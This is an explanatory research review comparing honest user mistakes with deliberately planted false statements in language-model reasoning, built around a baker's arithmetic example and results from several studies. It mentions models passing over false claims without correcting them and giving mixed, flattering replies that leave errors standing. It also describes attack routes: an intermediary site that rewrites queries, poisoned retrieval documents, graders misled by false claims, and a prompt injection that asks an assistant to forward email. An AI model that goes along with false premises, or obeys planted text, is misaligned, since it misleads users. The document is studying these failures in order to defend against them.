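# Planted errors and honest mistakes in language model reasoning: comparing the risks and deciding what to publish

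## How the same error can be an accident or an attack

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. On problems with several steps, most current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before the final answer. Models reason from statements by users and third parties, and some of these statements are false. A user may have made an honest mistake, or someone else may have planted the false statement to produce a wrong answer. Researchers study honest mistakes as a reliability problem and planted errors as a security problem, often with similar experiments.

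In a primary-school arithmetic problem, a baker fills 8 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many are left? The correct working is 8 × 15 = 120, then 120 − 70 = 50. If the question comes with the equation 8 × 15 = 110 and the model accepts it, the model will calculate 110 − 70 = 40 in its chain of thought and answer that 40 rolls are left. The subtraction is correct, but the wrong product makes the answer ten too low.

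The model receives the same characters in two versions of the story. In the first, a student supplied the equation. She multiplied by hand, carried a 3 where she should have carried a 4, and pasted her unfinished work into a chat window to get help. This is an unintended mistake, a false or garbled statement that a user includes without knowing it is wrong. In the second, the student typed only the question, and the operator of the homework website she uses to reach the model added the equation without telling her. This is error injection, the deliberate placing of a false statement or faulty step where a model will reason from it.

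The accident and the attack differ in ways the text doesn't show. The student wanted the right answer, and her error is whatever her arithmetic happened to produce. It mainly harms her. The operator wanted her to get a wrong answer, can try a hundred wrong equations to find the most damaging one, and harms somebody else.

A planted error is one that experimenters put into a model's input, whether to imitate an accident or an attack. A searched error is a planted error or other disturbance that they chose from many candidates because it does the most damage. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, planted equations without searching for the most damaging ones. They based the equations on documented human errors (a changed number, a changed operator, swapped operands) and saw accuracy fall in all eight models they tested. In the baker's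 problem, those errors might be 8 × 15 = 110, 8 + 15 = 23 and 70 − 120 = −50.

### Why a model may follow a false statement

Developers train models to do what users ask. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, an assistant must try to follow every applicable instruction from developers and users. A user who attaches an equation to a question normally means it as an instruction to use the equation, and Feng and colleagues argue that models treat it that way. But under the *Model Spec*, an instruction does not apply if the assistant suspects it is mistaken, and a user's stated opinion should not change the facts in the answer to an objective question. An assistant that met this standard would tell the student that 8 × 15 is 120. OpenAI adds that its released models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

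A routine task can keep a model from correcting a false claim that it would otherwise correct. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside an ordinary work request with some background, an output format and an instruction discouraging unsolicited comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3 per cent of the claims in isolation and 10.0 per cent inside the request. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 99.0 and 68.3 per cent. The gap is very large, but it probably overstates what a typical user would meet. The request discouraged comment and each claim could go through as many as ten framings, so the rates seem closer to a worst case than to an average. Chen and colleagues distinguish this failure from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter a user, because the pressure comes from the task and not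 from the user's opinions.

They also examined the internal workings of one of the open models, Qwen3.5-9B, using 134 claims that it corrected in isolation but let pass in a task. The model's internal encoding of the claim hardly changed between the two conditions, and they conclude that the model detects the error but fails later, when it selects a response. The similarity shows that the task barely affects how the model encodes the claim, but it is weaker evidence that the encoding includes any judgement that the claim is false.

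The wording of the request matters in newer models too. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, on false statements in five languages. Most of the models objected less often when the user asked for search terms or academic papers about the statement than when the user asked whether it was true. Statements that the user attributed to a textbook drew fewer objections than those attributed to a friend. Of the replies to requests for information, 29.4 per cent both objected to the statement and affirmed it. After a mixed reply like this, an error may survive. For example, a student who reads that her equation is a thoughtful start, though some would put the product nearer 120, may well keep her answer of 110. It therefore helps to use the term "factual correction" only for replies that both identify an input as wrong and give the right replacement.

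The 110 gets into the chain of thought because the model follows instructions. It stays there because the model predicts each new piece of text from everything before it, including its own earlier steps. *Stepwise Reasoning Disruption Attack of LLMs* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this dependence, using faulty early steps to cause faulty later ones.

However, the model does not always follow the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes after experimenters insert a wrong step: the model may bypass the step, correct it or propagate it. With the baker's rolls, a model that bypasses the equation works from 120 without comment, one that corrects it points out that the product is 120, and one that propagates it subtracts 70 from 110. The student learns of her slip only if the model corrects it, but bypassing and correcting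 give the same final answer, so scoring final answers alone cannot distinguish them.

Models often recover from errors under some conditions. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers took chains of thought that had led nine open-weight models to correct answers, cut them off at set points, inserted a disturbance such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, and let each model continue. The models mostly still reached the right answer. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and all did worse when the disturbance came early. Short expressions of doubt, such as "wait", often accompanied the recovery. These results are evidence against the simple view that errors carry through to the final answer, but they don't settle the student's case. The errors were inserted into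 the model's own reasoning, on problems that all nine models could solve, whereas a user's equation arrives before the reasoning begins, and the user appears to endorse it.

A model can also be right to accept a statement that looks false. In base eight, the only digits are 0 to 7 and "10" means eight, so 14 + 57 = 73, an example from *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025). In ordinary decimal arithmetic, the sum is 71 and the same line is wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) used addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 to test whether models could work under unfamiliar assumptions, and a teacher or novelist may make similar requests. A model that "corrects" 73 to 71 in a lesson on base eight makes a false challenge, which is an objection to a sound premise. Training a model to distrust everything it receives would therefore replace the error of accepting false premises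 with the error of challenging sound ones.

### Routes to another person

A harmful attack needs a route from the person who plants the error to a different person who relies on the result. Someone who types 8 × 15 = 110 into her own private chat, knowing it is false, and gets the answer 40 has deceived nobody. She could send the 40 to a friend, but she could just as easily have made the number up. Security researchers describe the route in a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they can change, what they want and who is harmed.

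The homework website is an example of the intermediary platform in Peng and colleagues' threat model. Many people use language models through a third party's service, and a dishonest provider can alter what passes between user and model without access to the model's internals. The user still sees a complete, natural-looking solution. This threat model assumes a lot of control, and a provider who has it could simply replace the final answer. The case for a subtler method therefore rests on the claim that users easily spot an answer that does not match its working. Peng and colleagues tested how noticeable the tampering was with GPT-4o as the reader instead of people.

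An attacker who uses a shared document or web page needs much less, only the ability to write somewhere that other people's models read. OpenAI describes a user who pastes in text without reading it carefully, and a web page that an adversary has corrupted since the user last checked it. Some systems search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the model's input. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on model reasoning, describes a method of planting documents with fabricated reasoning in such a collection. The attacker usually cannot know who will ask what, so these attacks are less precise.

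A tool is a program that the model calls while it works, such as a calculator, a search engine or a stock database. Someone who controls the tool or its data can deliberately make it return 110 rolls, but it can also return that figure because a clerk mistyped the stock count last week. Similarly, a web page can be wrong because someone planted an error or because it is out of date.

With an automated grader or classifier, the attacker can be the person who submits the text. Developers use models to score or sort texts, and OpenAI's alignment blog describes a grader model that works from a short rubric for each case. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) includes a test that shows how a false statement might mislead a grader. The task is to add 75 and 48 in base nine. One candidate solution correctly gets 134, while the other adds in decimal, gets 123,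 and falsely claims to have used base nine. A grader that accepts the claim rewards the wrong solution, which harms whoever relies on the grade.

Some graders are protected against this. The one in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) decides whether an assistant's reply challenges or goes along with a false premise (an untrue assumption in a question or request). Its instructions include both the false premise and the correct information, so it doesn't have to work out the truth itself. Graders of open-ended essays are rarely given the correct information.

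### False statements, typing errors, irrelevant text and planted commands

Studies of "noisy", "corrupted" or "adversarial" input often put quite different things under one heading. The baker's problem can hold all of them.

| Kind of text | Example in the baker's problem | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The equation 8 × 15 = 110 | Work out or recall that the product is 120 |
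| Typing error | "8 trasy with 15 rolls each" | Recover the intended word |
| Irrelevant text | A paragraph on the history of rye bread | Leave it aside |
| Planted command | A line in a pasted recipe that orders the model to do some other task | Recognise that the order does not come from the user |

Security researchers call the planted command prompt injection, and people often confuse it with error injection. In OpenAI's example, a pasted article on productivity has a postscript asking the assistant to search the user's email for sensitive data and forward it. Under OpenAI's rule, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority, so an assistant should not follow instructions in them unless someone with authority has said otherwise. The rule does little about a false figure, because a figure is not an instruction. If a user asks the model to take the number of rolls from a web page and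 the page wrongly gives 110, the user still wants the model to use the page's number.

The categories overlap. A typist who writes 102 for 120 has made both a typing error and a false statement, and OpenAI's example of a user's slip is a forgotten "not", which reverses the meaning of a sentence. Even so, results for one kind of text are weak evidence about another. von Recum and colleagues tested random characters and stray encyclopaedia paragraphs as well as wrong steps and invented facts, and usefully reported each separately. Hu and colleagues group the attack by Peng and colleagues with poisoned examples and altered system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) and call them all backdoors. But a backdoor usually means a hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger, and a wrong equation requires neither a trigger nor tampering with the model.

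The two research traditions also measure damage differently. Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly, but only 105 of those 150 when each comes with a wrong equation. Feng and colleagues report known-question accuracy, the share of originally correct answers that stay correct, which here is 70 per cent. Peng and colleagues report the attack success rate, the share that the attack turns wrong, which here is 30 per cent. Apart from chance, these are the same measurement. Models vary their answers from run to run, so a few of the 150 would go wrong on a second attempt even without the error. Feng and colleagues measure this variation separately, while an attack success rate on its own counts it as damage.

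### Three questions

An accidental error can occur without an attacker or a way to plant it, but nobody has chosen it for its effect. A successful attack may do far more damage than an accident, but attacks may still matter less overall if few people are in a position to carry them out.

OpenAI lists a user's probable mistake alongside text of doubtful origin, and in both cases advises the assistant to err on the side of asking the user before taking any action that could have serious consequences. That advice suits an assistant about to send money or delete files. It is less clear how it helps the student, whose assistant only gives an answer.

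A list of the errors that most mislead models is a dual-use finding because it helps people exploit a weakness as well as repair it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this, but published in full because they give more weight to unintended mistakes than to planted ones. In coordinated disclosure, an older practice from software security, the finder tells the affected developer about a weakness before publishing it and allows time to respond. This works most easily when one developer owns the flaw and can repair it, but models from many developers readily accept a user's wrong equation.

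## What theory says about comparing accidents with attacks

Feng and colleagues prioritize unintended mistakes because, as earlier researchers had noted, users may unknowingly include errors in mathematical queries. That priority may be right, but the frequency of mistakes isn't enough to establish it. Comparing the two risks also requires knowing how often models follow each kind of error, how often attackers try to plant errors, and how much harm the wrong answers do.

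### One weakness, two kinds of fault

Reliability and security engineers developed their ideas separately, and Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) set out to give them a shared vocabulary in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. In that vocabulary, a fault is the cause of a problem, an error is the part of the system's state that the fault makes wrong, and a failure is the wrong service that the user receives. In the baker's problem, the equation 8 × 15 = 110 is a fault, the 110 in the model's chain of thought is an error, and the answer of 40 rolls is a failure. AI researchers usually call the equation an error. Many errors never become failures, because a system may overwrite the wrong value or never use it.

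Avižienis and colleagues sort human-made faults by the person's objective. A malicious fault is one that someone introduces to cause harm. Nonmalicious faults include mistakes, which people make without being aware of them, and bad decisions, which people make deliberately but get wrong. The student's slip in carrying is a mistake, while a clerk who skips the stock count and enters last week's figure has made a bad decision. The taxonomy also separates accidents from incompetence, because some very harmful mistakes come from people who lack the skill for the job they took on. Incompetence makes a fault more likely to recur, since a student who never learned to carry will keep giving the model wrong equations, while one who slipped once may get the next product right.

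An outside fault, whether accidental or malicious, usually does harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the outside one through. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intrusion attempt to a physical disturbance that gets in because a device lacks shielding. The student's mistake and the dishonest website operator's planted error can both do harm through the same vulnerability, the model's tendency to work from a false equation. The taxonomy doesn't show which is the bigger problem. It counts a system as dependable if its failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable, but Avižienis and colleagues wrote that their field had not yet agreed on how to measure dependability and security.

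### Expected harm in an invented example

A simple way to combine frequency and severity is to multiply them:

Expected harm from accidents = queries × share containing an error × share of those errors that the model follows × average loss

Expected harm from attacks = attempts × success rate × average loss

Suppose that people send a model 1,000,000 queries in a month, 5 per cent of the queries contain an unintended mistake, the model follows 40 per cent of those mistakes, and each followed mistake wastes a quarter of an hour of somebody's time. The expected harm from accidents is 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5,000 hours. In the same month, attackers make 100 attempts and 80 per cent succeed. Those 80 successes do as much harm as the accidents only if each wastes about 62 hours, 250 times as much as a followed mistake. All of these numbers are invented, although the 40 per cent is close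 to the 41.75 per cent of planted errors that models followed by default in tests by Feng and colleagues.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change to the example | Expected harm from accidents | Loss per successful attack that would match it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 20,000 | 250 |
| Only 1 per cent of queries contain a mistake | 4,000 | 50 |
| The model follows 10 per cent of mistakes | 5,000 | 62.50 |
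| Every attack succeeds | 20,000 | 200 |
| Attacks succeed 40 per cent of the time | 20,000 | 500 |
| Attackers make 10,000 attempts | 20,000 | 2.50 |

The success rate has little influence on the result because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Even a perfect attack lowers the matching loss only from 250 to 200. The number of attempts and the loss per success have no such limit, and either can reverse the result. They are also the two inputs that a laboratory experiment on attacks can't supply.

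The formula counts attempts by query, not by attacker decision. If the operator of the homework website alters 10,000 questions with one line of code, that counts as 10,000 attempts, even though one attacker made a single decision. Similarly, a false figure on a popular web page counts once for each query in which a model reads it.

Average losses can also mislead. The average for accidents should cover only the mistakes the model follows. If models catch most mistakes in drug doses but follow mistakes in homework, an average over all mistakes will overstate the harm. A few severe accidents can also make up much of the total. If 20 of the 20,000 followed mistakes cause a loss of 1,000 each and the rest still cause a loss of 1, the expected harm roughly doubles, to 39,980.

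### Average-case and worst-case performance

The share of honest mistakes that a model follows measures its average-case performance, or how it does on the errors people happen to make. Its worst-case performance is how it does on the most damaging error an attacker could choose. Suppose students make ten different errors in the baker's problem equally often, and the model corrects nine of them but always follows 8 × 15 = 110. The model then misleads one in ten of the students who make an error. An operator who knows about that error can mislead all of them by planting it.

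Research on deliberate attacks often measures a mixture of the two. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed defences for image classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures. The standard measure in that literature is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathbb{1}\left(f(x+\delta_{adv})\neq y\right)\right]$$

Here x is a picture drawn at random, y is its correct label, δ<sub>adv</sub> is the most damaging small change that the researchers' search could find, and f gives the classifier's label. The bracket is 1 when the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. The researchers take the worst change for each picture and average over pictures. The equivalent for arithmetic would be to take the worst equation for each question and average over questions. An attacker who can also choose the question may do better than this average.

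The search is imperfect, so the measured figure is only the worst that it found. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later researchers showed to be weaker than first reported. They also cite their earlier result on an artificial dataset, where an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary test cases. A very low rate of accidental failure may therefore be weak evidence that a model can resist deliberate attacks.

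Rare events matter for accidents too. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns models that predict how an environment will change, recommends testing safeguards against accidental failures under worst-case or unusual conditions as well as typical ones. It recommends judging defences against attackers by how well they withstand an opponent who knows about them and adapts.

### What twenty tries are worth to an attacker

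An attacker who doesn't know the damaging equation can search for it by trying different planted errors. If each error works independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* errors works is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 20, this is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.88. Each additional error adds less to this chance, from 0.1 for the first to about 0.014 for the twentieth.

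Real variants are not independent, because a model that calculates 8 times 15 itself will reject 110, 112 and 130, while a model that copies whatever the user supplies will accept all three. Suppose that each wrong equation works with probability 0.2 on half of all questions and never works on the other half. The average is still 0.1, but 20 tries succeed on only 49 per cent of questions. If the model always follows wrong equations on a tenth of questions and never on the rest, 20 tries are no better than one. Avižienis and colleagues describe a similar problem with backup systems, where several copies of a component give little protection if one design flaw disables them all. But an attacker who uses each failure to choose the next variant can do better than the formula predicts.

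The attacker also needs feedback. There is a 0.88 chance that at least one of the 20 errors works, but an attacker who can't tell which one and plants one at random has only a 0.1 chance of success. The homework operator can get feedback easily, because they see every answer and can work out the correct one. Someone who plants a false figure on a web page may never see what other people's models did with it. They can test it on a private account first, but the victim may use a different model or ask a different question.

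Even with feedback, an attacker's success may be luck. The calculation assumes that a tenth of the variants work every time. Because models vary their answers from run to run, 0.1 could instead be the chance that any variant works on a given run. Twenty tests would still produce at least one success 88 per cent of the time, but the variant that succeeded would work on the next student only one time in ten. The attacker would have to test it again to tell whether it works reliably.

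Evidence from image classifiers is mixed on how hard this kind of search is. Gilmer and colleagues drew randomly angled lines across pictures of handwritten digits and submitted them to a classifier with a leading defence. The median number of queries needed to find an error was six, as expected if each line had an independent chance of about 0.12 of causing an error. However, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks of this general type, which use only a model's answers, do worse against commercial cloud services than published success rates of over 95 per cent suggest. It attributes the gap to common mistakes in how researchers test the attacks.

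### Does more common mean more important?

The "test set attack" that Gilmer and colleagues describe offers some support for concentrating on ordinary mistakes. The attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures in the hope that the classifier will get one wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed made the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures, which makes this attack easier. The same reasoning applies to false statements, because an attacker can plant any common mistake that already misleads a model. A repair that helps honest students would then also remove the simplest attacks.

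Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, gives the best reply in a separate subsection. He argues that for security, the volume of possible errors usually matters less than whether they are easy to find, work on many models and work repeatedly. Errors can make up a tiny fraction of all possible inputs and still be easy to exploit, because the attacker knows where to look. On this view, a developer could train a model to correct every typical student slip and still leave it vulnerable to a strange equation that no student would write.

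Goodfellow proposes weighing accidents and attacks by how often an attacker is likely to be present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended classifier makes more errors than an undefended one on ordinary pictures and fewer on attacked ones. The defence is worth having only if attackers account for at least 7.1 per cent of inputs. This threshold implies that the defence lowers the error rate on attacked pictures by about 13 times as much as it raises the rate on ordinary ones. The threshold applies only if every error does the same harm. If an error under attack did 250 times as much harm as an ordinary one, as in the invented example, the threshold would fall to about 0.03 per cent.

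A successful attack will probably do more harm than an honest mistake, because an attacker can choose a target where a wrong answer does serious damage and can repeat a method that works until somebody stops it. Students make mistakes wherever they are working, mostly where the stakes are low.

Attackers also adapt, so the benefit of a repair may not last. If developers halve the share of honest mistakes that a model follows, they halve the expected harm from accidents, because students won't invent new slips to get round the repair, as an attacker might. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) studies defences against people who copy a model by training another on its outputs. One defence removed most of the copier's advantage under one set of assumptions but failed when the copier could add a single token (a word or part of a word) to the start of the text. Gilmer and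 colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker must go first, since the defender can then collect examples of the attack and train on them.

But the threat of a platform ban or a court's punishment can deter attackers. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban someone after the first prohibited upload, which would leave that person little chance to search for one that gets through. Penalties can't deter honest mistakes, such as a student forgetting to carry a digit.

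Accidents can also happen together. A misprint in a popular textbook may put the same wrong equation into thousands of queries in one week. Avižienis and colleagues call faults with a common cause related faults. This correlation leaves expected harm unchanged but makes extreme outcomes far more likely. In the invented example, independent accidents would produce close to 20,000 units of harm every month. If all million queries instead relied on one source, with a 2 per cent chance that it was wrong and the model followed it, the expected harm would still be 20,000 units, but it would come from a 2 per cent chance of 1,000,000 units of harm.

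Ranking risks by expected harm alone has a weakness, because a hospital or a bank might reasonably regard those two cases as very different. Avižienis and colleagues sort failures into levels of severity and describe how engineers set a maximum acceptable probability for each. They allow that the harm from the most serious failures may be incommensurable with the benefit of the service, in which case no number of spoiled homework answers would equal one death. This approach can make either attacks or accidents the priority, because it ranks both a rare attack on a drug-dosing system and a rare accident there above a million small slips.

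### Which attackers are realistic?

These arguments depend on what attackers actually do. Gilmer and colleagues complain that much of the research on defences assumes an attacker who may make only tiny changes to a picture, and they couldn't find a compelling real case in which an attacker would be limited in that way. In one popular example, an attacker alters a stop sign slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking the sign over would be easier and would work against any car. Wind can also blow a sign over, so designers have to deal with missing signs even if nobody attacks.

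They suggest asking whether the attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal. The dishonest provider in Peng and colleagues' threat model has one, but someone who can write only to a web page has no access to the final answer. Goodfellow defends the more artificial experiments as basic research that may help security later, even if they don't describe a present threat.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) take the criticism further in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, where they argue that real attackers use much simpler tactics than many laboratory attacks do. Those laboratory attacks rely on gradients, which are calculations from a model's internals that show which small changes to an input would most increase its error. In their conference slides, the researchers report finding no incident in a public database of AI failures that stemmed from such attacks. They also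 examined phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, that a security company's detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and others that they looked at closely used decades-old tricks.

Apruzzese and colleagues offer an economic explanation: attackers choose the method that works with the fewest resources, and don't bother if every method takes too many. Research papers usually measure effort in queries, which leaves out people's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam filter, in which several layers of checks delay and obscure the result, so an attacker gets little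 of the feedback needed to search for a way past it.

If attackers who plant false statements behave the same way, they will mostly guess. A guessed equation may be no more damaging than a student's mistake, so the attack would succeed about as often as the model follows honest mistakes. In the invented example, a success rate of 40 per cent raises the matching loss from 250 to 500. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a more recent paper on detecting network break-ins, still describes simple changes made without any access to the model as the most practical attacks in that field.

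One strong reply is that attackers can search without gradients, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out, by trying random changes and keeping whichever works best. This is easier with a public chatbot than with a spam filter, because anyone can ask the chatbot questions and read its answers at once. The other strong reply is that evidence about real attacks is missing. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* collected only 32 AI security incidents, and found that published accounts leave out details needed to establish the attackers' motives. A successful error injection would be particularly hard to notice, because the victim sees only a wrong answer like those models give by accident. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove their claim about real attackers.

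Under the economic argument, the comparison can also change over time. A student's wrong answer is worth almost nothing to an outsider, but a wrong figure in a model that approves payments could be worth a great deal. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) predicts that the danger will grow as developers put models into more systems that people have reason to manipulate. This would raise both the number of attempted attacks and the loss from each success, the two inputs that could most easily reverse the comparison.

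## Experiments that plant ordinary mistakes

How often a model follows a mistake is the easiest part of the comparison to measure, because experimenters can plant the mistake and compare the model's answers with and without it. Feng and colleagues did this with 100 mathematics questions from each of four standard collections. They kept only questions that GPT-4 could answer and whose solutions took at least five steps.

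GPT-4 wrote correct equations for each question, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then introduced errors by changing numbers or operators or by swapping operands. When it changed a number, it usually altered the value by about 10% and otherwise added or removed a digit, so 8 × 15 = 120 might become 8 × 15 = 132 or 8 × 15 = 20. Eight models from 2024 answered every question five times. One of them was GPT-4o-mini, which was therefore tested on errors it had written.

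The table gives known-question accuracy in per cent, which covers only the questions that a model first answered correctly without the error.

| Model | No error | Wrong equations | Wrong equations, told to correct them | Wrong equations, told to follow them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.73 | 40.74 | 26.80 | 40.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.25 | 38.41 | 38.67 | 31.45 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88.43 | 38.30 | 44.11 | 31.23 |
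| Llama 3.2 90B | 96.43 | 56.69 | 69.06 | 53.91 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 95.22 | 73.46 | 74.93 | 69.57 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.92 | 26.38 | 21.39 | 32.64 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 88.20 | 55.84 | 54.98 | 56.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.03 | 85.64 | 88.21 | 82.49 |

Every model lost accuracy, from 12 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to about 50 for Mixtral 8×7B and two of the Llama models. Some of the loss is ordinary variation from run to run, which is large for the smallest Llama model. That model missed 59 per cent of the questions it had once answered correctly when it was given wrong equations, and 28 per cent of them on a repeat without any error.

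Warning the models that the user's input could be wrong, and telling them to point out and correct any errors, raised the accuracy of Llama 90B by 12 points but lowered that of Llama 1B by 14. For the other six models, the 95 per cent confidence intervals with and without the warning overlap, so the small gain for GPT-4o-mini and the small loss for Mixtral 8×7B could be due to chance.

### What the models did with the equations

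Feng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label 400 responses by how the model handled the wrong equations. Without the warning, 14.50 per cent of responses contained an objection to the equations and 9.75 per cent made a factual correction. With the warning, 83.00 per cent contained an objection. These comprised 48.25 per cent that made a factual correction and 34.75 per cent that left an error uncorrected or introduced a new one.

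Telling a model to correct mistakes can do harm. With that instruction, the smallest Llama model objected in 51.50 per cent of cases, up from 2.25 per cent, but nearly all of the new objections came with a wrong replacement. A student who supplied 8 × 15 = 110 might be told that the product is 125, when it is 120.

For GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, the warning raised the share of cases in which the model objected from 9.25 to 94.25 per cent, but raised accuracy by less than three points. Without the warning, the model must often have worked around the wrong equations without mentioning them, so the student would get the right answer without learning that her product was wrong. The warning is therefore much more useful for a tutoring service than the change in accuracy suggests.

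By default, models followed 41.75 per cent of the wrong equations, and 63.47 per cent of those cases ended in incorrect reasoning. So more than a third of the followed errors apparently did no damage. One question that Feng and colleagues reproduce shows how this can happen. It asks for the last digit of (5! × 5! + 6! × 5!) ÷ 3, where 5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The planted equation has 7! in place of 6!. A model that follows it gets 206,400 instead of 33,600, but both end in 0. The other equation supplied as wrong for that question, 7! = 7 × 6!, is true.

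### How the design affects the results

The prompt encouraged models to trust the equations. It said they "can be used to solve the problem", and the single worked example before them used the same wording with correct equations. A student who pastes in unfinished work and asks for help endorses it less strongly, and may even be asking the model to check it. Models could therefore follow real students' errors less often.

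Feng and colleagues conclude that models treat false input as an instruction by default, because accuracy was about the same when the prompt explicitly told models to follow the equations. This is weak evidence, since the default prompt was already close to such an instruction. Models given the explicit instruction also followed only 37.75 per cent of the wrong equations, slightly fewer than without it. If the models were simply obeying, the explicit instruction should have made them follow more.

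The warning came with a worked example in which the model begins by declaring each supplied equation wrong and replacing it. A small model could easily copy that opening without being able to work out the replacements, which would explain Llama 1B's wrong corrections. In the cases that Feng and colleagues print, every supplied equation has also been altered. A student's work more often has one mistake among several correct lines, and a model that had learned to reject everything would also replace the correct ones.

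Some of the errors are also unlike those people make. Feng and colleagues took their categories from research on how people go wrong in mathematics, but a program chose the change within each category at random. In a question about an evenly spaced sequence of numbers, the correct equation for the fiftieth term is *a* + 49*d*, where *a* is the first term and *d* is the gap between terms. The altered version reads *d* = *a* ÷ fiftieth term × 53. A student probably wouldn't write this, and it may be easier for a model to detect, or harder for it to work around, than a forgotten carry.

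The accuracy figures are more reliable than the figures for following. Three students checked a sample of the labels. Their agreement on whether a final answer was correct had a kappa of 0.95, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.43 for whether a model had followed a wrong equation. The instructions counted partial following, such as copying one number from a wrong equation into an otherwise different step, and people can reasonably disagree about what qualifies. The gap between 41.75 and 37.75 per cent is too small to mean much with labels this uncertain.

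### Newer models and unfinished working

The models Feng and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones do much better at this kind of arithmetic. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models primary-school word problems with the first few steps of a solution and asked them to finish it. Each model was given 100 problems for each of five kinds of disturbance, once with clean working and once with disturbed working. Comparing the two separates the effect of the disturbance from the effect of having to continue somebody else's solution.

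The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Disturbance | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in an equation | −18.0 | −58 | −25 | −7 | +1 |
| Changed units | −8.6 | −33 | −20 | −8 | −2 |
| False equation credited to the problem's author | −2.8 | −7 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Missing steps | −2.2 | −15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
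| Irrelevant additions | −0.4 | −6 | −4 | 0 | +1 |

With 100 problems in each cell, a change of one or two points is too small to interpret, but the large differences between rows are informative. A wrong result did the most damage. A false equation credited to the problem's author did little, despite the claim to authority, probably because the correct equation was still there. A model that reads "8 × 15 = 120, but the author thinks it is 110" can use the correct number, while one that reads only "8 × 15 = 110" has to do the multiplication itself.

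The figures for changed units probably overstate the harm. The converted values, such as 14,400 seconds for 240 minutes, were correct, and Aravindan and Kejriwal caution that many of the questions didn't specify a unit. A model that answered in seconds when the answer key was in minutes could be marked wrong without having made a mistake.

GPT-4o-mini lost 25 points in Aravindan and Kejriwal's study and 12 in the one by Feng and colleagues, although the errors in the first were often cruder. Aravindan and Kejriwal altered results by rule, which produced lines such as 9 × 4 = 15 and 40 − 7 = 89. The position of the error may explain the difference. A model can ignore equations offered alongside a question, but when it has to continue a solution, it starts from the last line. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also used different questions and prompts.

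The crudeness of the planted errors also limits what the results show about newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash solved as many problems with wrong results planted as without them, and GPT-5.2 solved seven fewer in a hundred. But a model that catches 40 − 7 = 89 may still miss 8 × 15 = 110, which is the kind of mistake people actually make.

In individual replies, the models handled the same kind of error differently. In a problem about buttons, the working gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash, given 40 − 7 = 89, called it a typo and continued with 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the working for mistakes and also used 33, but it never identified the wrong line.

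A model can also go wrong without using the false value. One prompt gave Ministral 8B a problem in which someone adds five squats to their routine each day, along with a claim that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. The model didn't use the 4, but it treated the daily increase as itself growing by five and answered 60 instead of 45. Accuracy reflects this kind of damage, but a count of followed errors would miss it.

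### Model size

Larger models usually did better, but the size of the gain depended on the error. Aravindan and Kejriwal measure robustness as accuracy with the disturbance divided by accuracy without it. They estimate that a model with ten times as many parameters scores 0.19 higher on this ratio after a wrong result. The gain is 0.065 for changed units and about 0.03 for missing steps and the author's false equation. It is close to zero for irrelevant additions, because even the small models had little room to improve.

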